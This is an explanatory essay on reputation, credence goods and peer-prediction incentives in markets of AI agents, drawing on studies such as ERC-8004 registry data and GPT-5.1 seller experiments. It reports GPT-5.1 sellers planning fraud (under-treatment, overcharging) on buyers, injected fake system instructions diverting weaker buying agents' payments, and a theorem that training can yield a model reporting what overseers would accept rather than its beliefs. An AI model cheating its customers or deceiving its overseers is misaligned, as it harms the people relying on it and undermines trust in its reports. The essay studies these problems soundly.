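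The same logic applies to the seller in the earlier example. If being caught costs the seller *L* instead of all its future profits, honesty pays only when *q* × *d* × *L* is at least 3. At a discount factor of 0.9, all future profits are worth 30 in the period after the job. If a new name costs only 5, including the business lost while building it up, the required *q* rises from 0.11 to 0.67. If it costs less than about 3.3, cheating pays even when discovery is certain.

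An entry fee could make it costly to start over under a new name, but Friedman and Resnick note that a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. They prefer an intermediary that gives each person a single pseudonym per community, using a cryptographic method that prevents the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it has certified. Players would then refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't have one. This keeps people anonymous and makes full cooperation possible again, but someone still has to establish that each applicant is a different person, which may be harder when the applicants are programs.

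*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) adds that a better reputation can make cheating more tempting, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a good name. For example, an agent might earn a 5 per cent fee on the money it handles, be able to steal 80 per cent of it, and need to spend 10 on a new identity afterwards. Leaving aside the cost of good work and any future business, the gain from stealing instead of working honestly is 75 per cent of the money handled, minus 10. An agent handling 10 would therefore lose 2.5 by stealing, while one handling 100 would gain 65.

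A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can offset this. Suppose the deposit is 70 per cent of the money handled, and tying it up costs the agent 5 per cent of the deposit. The immediate gain from stealing 80 out of 100 then falls from 65 to −1.5. But deposits also make honest work less profitable. In Gatta and colleagues' model, theft always damages the agent's standing, as if *q* were 1. An agent whose customers seldom notice theft would need a larger deposit, and someone would still have to establish that it had cheated before taking the deposit.

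### What agent registries record

A shared record can make reputation work even when cheating is discovered much less often. Suppose a seller has ten buyers instead of one, and any buyer that discovers careless work tells the others, who all leave. At a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of discovery per job needed to deter cheating falls from about 11 per cent to 1.2 per cent, even if the seller could cheat all ten at once. This works only if the reports are true and the seller can't return under a new name.

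The best-documented attempt to build such a record for AI agents is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, a public ledger (blockchain) that no single company controls. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from clients, and one for independent checks of the agents' work. Only the last is designed to record verified outcomes. A later draft required clients to include a score from 0 to 100 in their feedback but made proof of payment optional. The draft also warned that an operator could still inflate an agent's score by creating fake clients (a Sybil attack).

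The identity and feedback registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registries' records on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 13 May. They found no working registry of independent checks on any of the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
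| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

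Hardly any of the ratings in these registries come with evidence that a deal took place. Reviewers might have paid for work without attaching the proof, so Xiong and colleagues looked directly for payments on Base. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers there had sent anyone a payment of the type the researchers searched for.

The Sybil figures are less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts were first funded from a common source, but unrelated customers of one exchange could also fit that pattern. They also found accounts that moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent customers. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) found similarly concentrated feedback for the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, with one address submitting 645 of the 980 records.

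Even a genuine rating may have little effect on the average, because the deployed contract lets any account except the agent's own owner or operator submit almost any number. Some accounts use the score field for an agent's revenue in dollars. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 could reduce the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero, even though it has 1,552 ratings. The contract can also average ratings from selected reviewers only, but a buyer would first need to know which reviewers to trust.

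Little money may have depended on these scores so far. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on Base with identifiable payments had received $0.70, but they did not test whether false ratings had caused anyone to lose money. The records also don't show how agents would behave if ratings were reliable. An experiment with GPT-5.1 in the next section tests this more directly.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying every rating to a settled payment or a confirmed task. This would make fake reviews more expensive, but a receipt only shows that a client paid. A client that can't tell careful work from careless work will rate both the same, and *q* will still be 0.

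*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to verification. A client places its payment in escrow, and only a designated evaluator can mark the job as completed. The completed job can then count towards the seller's reputation. This record is only as reliable as the evaluator, which must be able to judge the work and have reasons to be honest. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) would include in each reputation record how rigorously the work was checked, so that a quick automated test doesn't count as much as an expert review. It would also keep separate records for different kinds of task, since an agent that is good at fixing bugs may be bad at security audits.

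Buyers can also limit what they stand to lose. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that a high score doesn't limit how much a buyer might entrust to an agent, and proposes payment limits that an operator can't raise by creating fake identities. Such a limit would be useful even at *q* = 0, because it would cap the buyer's loss, though it would give the seller no reason to be careful.

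## What happens in a market where buyers cannot judge what they bought?

A bad reputation can deter a seller from cheating only if buyers sometimes discover the cheating. With some services they seldom can, because only the seller knows what the buyer needed. After a garage replaces a gearbox, the car's owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether a cheaper repair would have worked. Economists call such a service a credence good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term, adding a third category to search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, which buyers can judge once they have used them.

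### Lemons and credence goods

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad used cars, gives the best-known model of badly informed buyers. Suppose half the used pumps on sale are good, worth 10 to a buyer and 8 to their owners. The other half are bad, worth 4 to a buyer and 2 to their owners. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most 7, their average value to a buyer. Owners of good pumps want at least 8, so they withdraw, and only bad pumps remain on sale.

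Buyers in this market find out soon after the sale what they bought, so a warranty can bring good pumps back onto the market. A credence good is harder to cover with a warranty, because the seller examines the buyer's problem, chooses what to do about it and writes the bill, and the buyer may never learn whether the choice was right.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, reduce the problem to two faults, one large and one small, and two repairs. The large repair fixes either fault, while the small repair fixes only the small one. The seller can cheat in three ways.

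| What the seller does | Name | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Small repair for a large fault | Under-treatment | A machine that still doesn't work |
| Large repair for a small fault | Over-treatment | A working machine and a bill for a large repair |
| Small repair for a small fault, billed as large | Overcharging | A working machine and a bill for a large repair |
| Large repair for a large fault | Honest service | A working machine and a bill for a large repair |

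Buyers can detect only under-treatment afterwards. Over-treatment wastes the extra cost of the large repair, while overcharging just moves money from the buyer to the seller, although it may drive customers away in the long run. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) notes that some economists use the term "credence goods" for goods whose benefit buyers never observe, such as tuna caught without harming dolphins. Buyers of those goods can't detect any kind of fraud.

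### How prices can make a seller honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that competition can produce honest service under either of two rules. Under verifiability, the buyer doesn't know which repair was needed but can see and prove which one the seller did, so the seller can't bill a small repair as a large one. Under liability, the seller must fix the problem but can bill for either repair.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), several sellers compete, and prices are whole numbers. The small repair costs the seller 2 and the large one 6, and the two faults are equally likely. A working machine is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer that stays out of the market gets 1.6.

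With neither rule, a selfish seller always does the small repair and bills the higher price. The machine then works half the time, so the buyer's expected gain is 5 minus that price. The buyer will enter the market at a price of 3, which leaves it 2, but not at 4, which leaves it 1. Sellers therefore charge 3 and earn 1 per job. The buyer and seller together gain 3 per job, compared with 6 if sellers were honest.

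Under verifiability, the seller prefers whichever repair has the larger margin (price minus cost). A buyer that knows the costs can therefore predict from the prices which repair the seller will choose.

| Price of small repair | Price of large repair | Seller's margins | What the seller does | What the buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 and 0 | Always the small repair | 5 − 3 = 2 |
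| 3 | 7 | 1 and 1 | The repair the machine needs | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 and 2 | Always the large repair | 10 − 8 = 2 |

When margins are equal, a seller gains nothing by cheating, so competing sellers charge 3 and 7. A buyer that looked only for low prices would choose 3 and 6 instead and lose 3 as a result.

The seller has no positive reason to be honest at 3 and 7 either. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent seller does the right repair, and note that slight guilt would have the same effect. They also assume that buyers know the sellers' costs, which they call a very strong assumption.

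Liability requires less of the buyer. The seller does the cheapest repair that works, which costs it 4 on average, and always bills the higher price. Buyers can therefore ignore the lower price and choose the seller whose higher price is lowest. Competition brings that price down to 5, leaving the seller an average profit of 1 and the buyer a gain of 5. Overcharging continues, but does no harm because buyers allow for it when they choose a seller. If both rules apply, the margins no longer have to match, but the margin on the large repair must not exceed the margin on the small one. Prices of 3 and 6, for example, would also produce honest service.

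Neither verifiability nor liability requires the buyer to learn which fault the machine had. Verifiability requires a reliable record of the work, and liability requires someone who can establish that the machine still fails and make the seller fix it.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's result also assumes that all buyers are alike and that they stay with the seller who examined the machine. Cheap second opinions can undermine liability when the buyer can't verify the repair. If most sellers charge a flat 5, a rival can attract buyers with small faults by doing only small repairs and charging 3. The other sellers are left with large faults, which cost 6 each to repair, so they have to raise their price. Sellers end up specialising, and some buyers pay for two examinations.

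Dulleck and colleagues tested both rules on 936 people. Liability made a crucial difference to efficiency, but verifiability had "at best a minor" effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often did too little.

### One-shot markets between GPT-5.1 agents

Erlei and Meub ran the same kind of market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in every role. Four sellers posted prices, and each of four buyers chose a seller or stayed out. The sellers also decided in advance how they would treat each buyer, so their plans are known even for buyers who didn't choose them. Depending on the condition, one sentence in the prompt told sellers to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the two sides' total payoff. In a fourth, default condition, sellers got no objective.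 There were 50 one-shot markets for each condition under each of three sets of rules, 600 in total.

| Sellers | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 and 8, no buyers | 4 and 7, all buyers | 8 and 8, all buyers |
| Self-interested | 5 and 7, no buyers | 5 and 9, no buyers | 8 and 8, all buyers |
| Fair | 4 and 8, no buyers | 6 and 8, no buyers | 6 and 8, all buyers |
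| Total payoff | 2 and 6, nearly all buyers | 2 and 3, all buyers | 2 and 6, all buyers |

The table gives the average prices of the small and large repairs and how many buyers entered. With neither rule, buyers were right to avoid the default and self-interested sellers, which always planned to do the small repair and bill the higher price. But they also avoided fair sellers, which mostly planned to be honest. Honest service at prices of 4 and 8 would have given a buyer 4 on average, more than the 1.6 it got by staying out.

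Under verifiability, buyers didn't work out the sellers' incentives from their margins. Default sellers had a margin of 2 on the small repair and 1 on the large one, so buyers should have expected the small repair and a payoff of 1. Every buyer entered anyway. Self-interested sellers had equal margins of 3, which in theory should lead to honest service and a payoff of 3, yet no buyer entered. Buyers were right to stay away, because fraud was widespread in these sellers' plans too. GPT-5.1 didn't become honest even though equal margins had removed the reward for cheating.

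Liability brought every buyer into the market. Default and self-interested sellers still kept most of the gains, because they charged 8 rather than the 5 that theory predicts. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) also found, in an earlier simulation with liability, that every buyer entered and prices were mostly near 8. Sellers told to maximise the total payoff also overcharged in that simulation, which is consistent with their instruction because overcharging doesn't change the total.

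### Sixteen rounds with the same sellers

Erlei and Meub then let the agents trade for 16 rounds, in 15 markets per condition. They left out liability, which had already led every buyer to enter the market.

After each round, buyers learned their own payoff but not what had happened to other buyers. If a buyer paid 4 and ended the round with −4, its machine still didn't work. Large repairs never fail, so the buyer knew the seller had under-treated it. A buyer that ended with 6 couldn't tell honest service from over-treatment or overcharging. Sellers' labels changed every round except in the reputation conditions, where they stayed the same and a buyer could avoid a seller that had under-treated it.

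If a seller always did the small repair, a regular customer could therefore tell in about half of the jobs. In theory this shouldn't matter, because everyone knew which round was the last and could reason backwards from it.

The table below covers markets with neither verifiability nor liability. Each cell gives the figure without reputation, then with it. Incomes are per round. Together, the four buyers and four sellers could earn 24 if all service were honest, and would earn 6.4 if nobody traded. The last row comes from Dulleck and colleagues' experiment.

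| Sellers | Buyers entering | Under-treatment | Overcharging | Price paid | Income per buyer | Income per seller | Market income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 77% / 88% | 100% / 87% | 62% / 100% | 4.66 / 4.63 | 1.61 / 2.87 | 2.04 / 2.17 | 14.6 / 20.2 |
| Self-interested | 67% / 78% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 95% | 3.95 / 4.11 | 2.50 / 0.87 | 1.31 / 1.57 | 15.2 / 9.8 |
| Fair | 100% / 99% | 2% / 5% | 4% / 21% | 4.37 / 5.32 | 5.55 / 4.42 | −0.01 / 0.93 | 22.2 / 21.4 |
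| Total payoff | 100% / 100% | 6% / 3% | 7% / 7% | 3.43 / 3.42 | 6.23 / 6.42 | −0.82 / −1.06 | 21.7 / 21.4 |
| People | 73% / 85% | 73% / 64% | 79% / 62% | 5.35 / 5.80 | 1.21 / 0.94 | 2.36 / 2.65 | 14.3 / 14.4 |

Playing repeated rounds brought buyers into the market because sellers cut their prices over the first few rounds. It didn't make default or self-interested sellers honest. Buyers kept returning to these sellers as long as prices were low, but the prices weren't low enough to make buying worthwhile. A buyer that pays about 4 and always gets the small repair can expect to earn 1, less than the 1.6 it would get by staying out.

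Reputation appeared to help buyers when they faced default sellers and hurt them when they faced self-interested ones. With default sellers, it raised the market's total income over 16 rounds from 234 to 322, and nearly all the gain went to buyers. With self-interested sellers, the buyers' total income fell from 160 to 55, less than the 102 they could have had by never entering the market.

Much of this contrast may come from the mix of large and small faults that happened to arise. Based on the averages Erlei and Meub report, large faults made up about 31 per cent of treated cases without reputation and 52 per cent with it when sellers were self-interested. With default sellers, the shares were about 37 and 27 per cent. Each condition had more than 600 treated cases, so if each fault had independently had an even chance of being large, these shares should rarely have been more than 5 points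 from 50 per cent.

If exactly half the faults had been large and the agents had behaved the same way, reputation would have raised market income per round from 10.1 to 10.8 with self-interested sellers and from 10.7 to 12.7 with default ones. These figures are calculated from the published averages and are not Erlei and Meub's own findings, and buyers might have behaved differently after a different sequence of faults. Still, the figures suggest that reputation helped slightly with both kinds of seller.

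The same problem affects the results for verifiability. Erlei and Meub conclude that verifiability often makes these markets worse. Without reputation, market income with default sellers was 8.0 with verifiability and 14.6 without it. At even odds, it would be 11.9 with verifiability and 10.7 without it. Default and self-interested sellers still under-treated at least 97 per cent of large faults. But the record of the work stopped them from billing the small repair as a large one, so the average price paid fell to between 2.7 and 2.9. At even odds, a buyer that entered would have earned 2.1 to 2.5 on average, instead of 0.3 to 1.1.

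The sellers' instructions mattered far more than either verifiability or reputation. Fair sellers and those maximising the total payoff rarely under-treated anyone, and their markets earned most of the possible 24. However, sellers maximising the total payoff lost money when there was neither verifiability nor reputation. Under verifiability, fair sellers earned more per round than self-interested ones, both without reputation (0.85 against 0.54) and with it (1.15 against 0.85). All the sellers in a market had the same instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether a firm would gain by deploying a fair agent against selfish rivals, or how buyers could recognise one.

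### How people compare

People cheated less uniformly than GPT-5.1 did. When neither rule applied, human sellers under-treated 64 to 73 per cent of large faults, while the models' rates were close to either 0 or 100 per cent, depending on the prompt. Human buyers also spread out across more sellers, so a human seller with any customers averaged about 1.5, compared with roughly 3 for a GPT-5.1 seller, because GPT-5.1 buyers tended to pick the same cheap seller. Human sellers usually earned more than their buyers, whereas the models' markets mostly favoured buyers. Part of that difference comes from the design, which gave human sellers an outside option of 1.6 and model sellers nothing.

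Among people, verifiability reduced under-treatment from 73 to 53 per cent without reputation, and from 64 to 36 per cent with it. Erlei and Meub call this a strong improvement, while Dulleck and colleagues, who could compare verifiability with liability, thought verifiability had little effect.

All the AI agents were copies of GPT-5.1, so these results may not hold for other models. The prompt also told the model to pretend to be a participant and find a strategy, which may have encouraged default sellers to treat fraud as part of the game. A business would probably give its agent more than one sentence about its aims.

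Another limit is that each buyer saw only its own history. If one seller served all four buyers and always did the small repair, at least one machine would still be broken in 94 per cent of rounds, so buyers that shared their results would spot such a seller almost at once. However, these buyers often went back to sellers whose repairs had failed them, so reports from other buyers might not have changed their choices.

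### Buyers that can ask questions

Erlei and Meub's buyers saw little besides prices and their own payoffs. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents could also search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents and compare offers. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. This shows that agents can find a suitable offer, but the businesses had no opportunity to do careless work after the sale, so the study did not test whether agents can get a seller to honour that offer.

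Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards or 50,000 satisfied customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, were more easily swayed. Fake credentials and fake popularity both increased the two open models' payments to the businesses that used them. Text written to look like a system instruction often diverted all of the weaker models' payments.

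Even the models that resisted false claims had trouble comparing offers. In tests with three competing proposals, agents chose the first to arrive 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues found that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. They warn that businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell. The agents also didn't learn from earlier purchases, so a customer misled by a fake award would not know to avoid that business the next time.

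## Can honest reports be paid for without an answer key?

A buyer that can't judge a repair could hire another agent to inspect it, but it would be paying for a report it can't judge either. Unlike the seller, the inspector gains nothing from what the buyer does next. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that advisers who care about the decision have an extra reason to mislead and need different incentives. A disinterested inspector has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to look closely at the repair unless its pay depends on the report.

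### Checking a few reports

Suppose first that the buyer eventually finds out whether the repair was careful. The inspector reports a probability *r* that it was, and the buyer pays according to a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives an agent its highest expected payment when it reports the probability it really believes. One example is the quadratic score, 1 − (*x* − *r*)², where *x* is 1 if the repair was careful and 0 if not. An inspector that believes the probability is *p* expects a score of

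1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

The inspector controls only the last term, and it loses least by reporting *r* = *p*.

Now suppose the buyer checks a report only with probability *q*, and pays nothing for a report it doesn't check. This multiplies the expected payment for every report by *q*, so *r* = *p* is still best. In Lehmann's example, someone who wants honest opinions on whether ten studies would replicate needs only some chance that at least one of them will be repeated. A scoring rule rewards honesty at any *q* above zero, whereas reputation deters careless work only when *q* is above a threshold.

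When reporting takes effort, rarer checks require larger payments. Suppose half of all repairs are careful, and looking at one costs the inspector 1 and gives it a judgement that is right 80 per cent of the time. An inspector that doesn't look reports a 0.5 chance that the repair was careful and always scores 0.75. One that looks reports 0.8 or 0.2 and scores 0.84 on average. If the buyer checks a share *q* of reports and pays *B* times the score for each one it checks, looking is worthwhile only if *q* × *B* × 0.09 is at least 1. *B* must therefore be at least about 11 if the buyer checks every report, 111 if it checks one in ten, and 1,111 if it checks one in a hundred. The buyer's average payment per report stays at about 9.3, because it pays only after a check. But it must be able to afford the occasional large payment, and the inspector must be willing to work for a small chance of getting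 one.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the general condition for checks to motivate effort. The probability of a check, multiplied by the extra reward that effort brings when a check happens, must at least compensate for the effort. If rewards are capped, as school grades are, checks must happen at some minimum rate.

The reward must also be worth something when the truth is known. Lehmann describes a firm that will pay an adviser at the end of the quarter for estimating its risk of going bankrupt during that quarter. The adviser collects only if the firm survives, so their best strategy is to report a risk of zero.

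Checks also work poorly if the agent can tell which reports the buyer can check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this problem in AI training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about the weather, and can check its answers about temperature and rainfall but not about sunshine. Training could produce a model that reports what it believes, or one that reports whatever the developers would judge to be true. The two models can give the same answers to every question the developers can check and still differ about sunshine. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest model, even if the feedback is always correct. Their theorem doesn't cover how often training would produce the dishonest model.

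### Paying for agreement

If nobody will ever check the reports, the buyer can hire two inspectors and pay both when their reports match. Economists call this output agreement. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a computer game that showed two players the same picture and rewarded them for typing the same label. The game was a cheap way to label data for machine learning. The weakness of output agreement, as Lehmann explains, is that players do best by guessing what most people would say. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

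Output agreement can also discourage inspectors from reporting careless work. Suppose 90 per cent of repairs are careful, and each inspector judges 80 per cent of all repairs correctly, with independent errors. When an inspector sees signs of carelessness, there is still a 69 per cent chance that the repair was careful, because most repairs are. The inspector expects the other to report "careless" only 38 per cent of the time, so it is more likely to get a match by reporting "careful". If both inspectors reason this way, they both always report "careful" and the buyer learns nothing.

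In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a remedy called peer prediction. The buyer uses the common prior to turn each report into a forecast of the other inspector's report, and pays for the accuracy of that forecast. In the example, a report of "careless" becomes a 0.38 probability that the other inspector will say "careless", and a report of "careful" becomes a 0.22 probability. If the other inspector is honest, an inspector that saw carelessness also believes the probability is 0.38, so hiding what it saw would lower its quadratic score by 0.028 on average.

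Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but there are others. If both inspectors say "careful" every time, each scores 0.95, compared with an average of 0.81 for honest reports. Neither gains by deviating alone, and they don't have to look at the repair. Peer prediction also requires the buyer to know the prior and how the inspectors update their beliefs, which Lehmann thinks is unlikely in most real applications.

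In a 2014 experiment that Gao ran with other colleagues, online workers played a simple peer prediction game over many rounds. They quickly coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, and were less truthful than a control group paid a fixed fee. Lehmann cautions that the simple, repeated game made it easy to coordinate. Honest reporting also took no effort, which favoured the fixed fee.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) works even if the buyer doesn't know the prior. The buyer asks each agent for its own answer and a prediction of how the others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than the agents predicted. Suppose many inspectors examine the same careless repair. About 80 per cent say "careless", and they expect 38 per cent of the others to agree. The remaining 20 per cent expect only 22 per cent to say "careless". The average prediction is therefore 35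 per cent, well below the actual 80. If the repair was careful, 80 per cent of inspectors say "careful" and the average prediction for that answer is 75 per cent. In both cases the correct answer is more common than predicted, so an inspector that saw carelessness does better by saying so, even if it expects to be in the minority.

The truth serum still relies on the agents sharing a prior, and the original version needs a large group. Later versions work with two or three agents, and some markets similarly pay traders according to a later report. But as Lehmann notes, the truth serum has untruthful equilibria that pay at least as much as honesty.

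### Comparing agreement across jobs

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, looked for a way to make agents put in effort when the buyer can't observe the truth or the effort. Their scheme gives each agent several jobs to judge. The score is how often two agents agree on the same job, minus how often one agent's report matches the other's on a different job. Agreement between reports on different jobs can't come from examining the jobs, so subtracting it removes the reward for always giving the popular answer.

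For example, suppose each job is equally likely to be good or bad, and two agents each judge jobs with 80 per cent accuracy and independent errors. If both report honestly, their reports on the same job match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their reports on different jobs match half the time.

| What the agents report | Agreement on the same job | Agreement on different jobs | Score |
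|---|---|---|---|
| Their honest judgements | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| "Good" every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both swap "good" and "bad" | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Only one swaps them | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| A superficial feature that both can see, present in half the jobs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The subtraction also solves the earlier problem, where an inspector sees carelessness although 90 per cent of repairs are careful. Honest inspectors report "careless" 26 per cent of the time overall. Reporting "careless" therefore gives this inspector an expected score of 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12, while reporting "careful" gives 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12.

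However, two honest agents earn the same score, 0.18, as two agents that have both swapped their labels. The score shows that the agents' reports carry information about the same thing, but not what their words mean. Lewis's signallers were in the same position, since red could as easily have stood for either state. The buyer has to get the shared description from somewhere else, such as ordinary language or a few jobs whose quality it already knows. If an agent is 80 per cent accurate, a simple majority over five known jobs has a 94 per cent chance of correctly showing whether it has swapped its labels.

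Shared errors are harder to deal with. Suppose half the sellers write long invoices, and length has nothing to do with quality. Two inspectors that say "good" whenever the invoice is long earn 0.50 each, as much as two inspectors that never make a mistake. An inspector that examines the work when the other judges by invoice length earns 0 and still bears the cost of the examination.

### Why a few checks can beat peer prediction

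Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme can't rule out agents all reporting some easily seen feature instead of their honest judgements if it relies only on their reports, without advance knowledge of how their information is correlated. In any situation where honest judgements form an equilibrium, there could also be a feature that every agent can see without effort and that produces reports with exactly the same statistical pattern. The scheme has to pay the same for both, so all the agents are better off reporting the feature and saving themselves the effort of judging. Some schemes guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, but they assume that each agent has just one piece of information about each job.

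Gao and colleagues recommend replacing peer prediction with spot checks. The buyer compares a random sample of reports with a trusted evaluator's, pays for agreement on those, and pays a fixed amount for the rest.

In the example, suppose the trusted evaluator is always right, examining a job costs 0.03, and the buyer scores checked reports by the same subtraction and pays a fixed amount for unchecked ones. A checked report scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on average if it is honest and 0 if it is based on the invoice. Checking 10 per cent of reports is enough to make honest work worthwhile, whatever the other inspector does. If the buyer instead pays the peer prediction score for unchecked reports, the inspectors can earn 0.50 on each by going by invoices, compared with 0.18 for honesty. The buyer then has to check about 56 per cent of reports before the inspectors are better off both being honest.

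These percentages are calculated from the example, but Gao and colleagues prove that the fixed payment needs no more checks than any peer-prediction scheme of this type that they knew of. They count only the cost of checking, assuming that rewards such as grades or badges cost the organiser nothing. They also report that fixed rewards with spot checks worked well over three years of peer grading in a large class.

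Gao and colleagues also describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that needs only a small amount of checking. It arranges student graders in a tree. Teachers check the graders at the top, and peer prediction rewards those on each lower level. If the top graders have enough reason to be honest, so do the graders on each level below, which makes honesty the only equilibrium. However, all the graders have to know which level they are on.

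### Risk, rankings and small numbers of jobs

Most peer prediction schemes guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that agents may want something else, such as a bonus for scores above a cutoff. One well-known scheme, the peer truth serum, pays for matches in proportion to the rarity of the answer. In the example where 90 per cent of repairs are careful, a match on "careless" would pay about 3.8 and a match on "careful" about 1.4. Honest reports would earn 1.17 on average, more than the 1 from always saying "careless". But an inspector that always says "careless" would earn the 3.8 on 26 per cent of jobs, compared with only 10 per cent for an honest one. If the inspector got a bonus only for a score above 3, it would do best to call every repair careless.

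One fix is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Any agent trying to win the prize then does best by maximizing its average score. But the lottery adds noise, which makes pay a poorer measure of effort. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by holding separate lotteries for several groups of jobs. For questions with two answers, they propose fixing the number of each answer in advance. If an inspector says "careful" too often, the scheme randomly switches some of those answers to "careless", so the inspector gains nothing by overusing the more common answer.

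Paying agents for agreeing with a peer works better for rankings than for ratings. An inspector may expect its peer to call almost any repair careful, but a comparison of two repairs has no such default answer. If the inspector thinks A is better than B, its peer is more likely to agree than to disagree. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore propose paying agents for each pair of items they put in the same order as a peer. They prove that under broad conditions, if the peer is honest, an honest ranking gives an agent the best chance of reaching any given level of pay. One condition is that the agents have no reason to favour any item before they examine it. If A came from a famous seller, an inspector might rank it first whatever it saw. Agents could also match perfectly by agreeing to rank everything alphabetically, so Chen and colleagues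 need to rule out such coordination to show that honesty pays at least as well as any other equilibrium.

The number of jobs matters too. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) looked for payment rules that never reward an agent for distorting its reports, however the two agents' information is correlated, and that pay nothing on average for unrelated reports. They show that, for questions with two answers, no useful rule of this kind works when the number of jobs is fixed at three or fewer. Exactly one works with four or five jobs, apart from changes of scale, and others work with six or more. If the buyer lets the number of jobs vary at random, a rule can work with fewer than three on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme needs only a few jobs because it makes assumptions about the agents' information, for example that the agents do better than chance.

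### Evidence from people

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honesty without verification and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, because the evidence is sparse and weak. Most of the schemes are hard to explain, and respondents can't follow incentives they don't understand. Many experimenters just tell respondents that honesty will maximise their pay. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and notes that the claim may be false, since it depends on everyone else being honest too.

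Telling people that honesty will pay does seem to make them more honest. In an experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people with real money at stake donated 44 per cent of their earnings, while people facing a hypothetical choice said they would give 77 per cent. A third group, given the same hypothetical choice but told that honesty would pay, said 47 per cent. In another study, by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee, 40 per cent of participants voted for a real donation and 81 per cent for a hypothetical one. The hypothetical figure fell to 66 per cent when participants were told that honesty would pay. Neither study tests the payment formula itself, and an agent that can calculate its own payments might not believe that honesty pays.

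The most encouraging trial in Lehmann's review is by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2021). They gave 1,284 online respondents ten forecasting tasks and randomly assigned them to a fixed fee, a proper scoring rule that pays for accuracy against the truth, or reciprocal scoring, which pays for predicting another group's forecasts. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than the fixed fee and slightly less accurate ones than the proper scoring rule, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant. Respondents under reciprocal scoring also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under the proper scoring rule.

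However, the other group consisted of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Respondents may have assumed that these forecasts would be close to the truth, and so tried to work out the truth. Two groups of ordinary forecasters predicting each other would have had less reason to do this. Lehmann also suspects that skilled forecasters would be better at colluding, and that experts might withhold private information the other group was unlikely to have.

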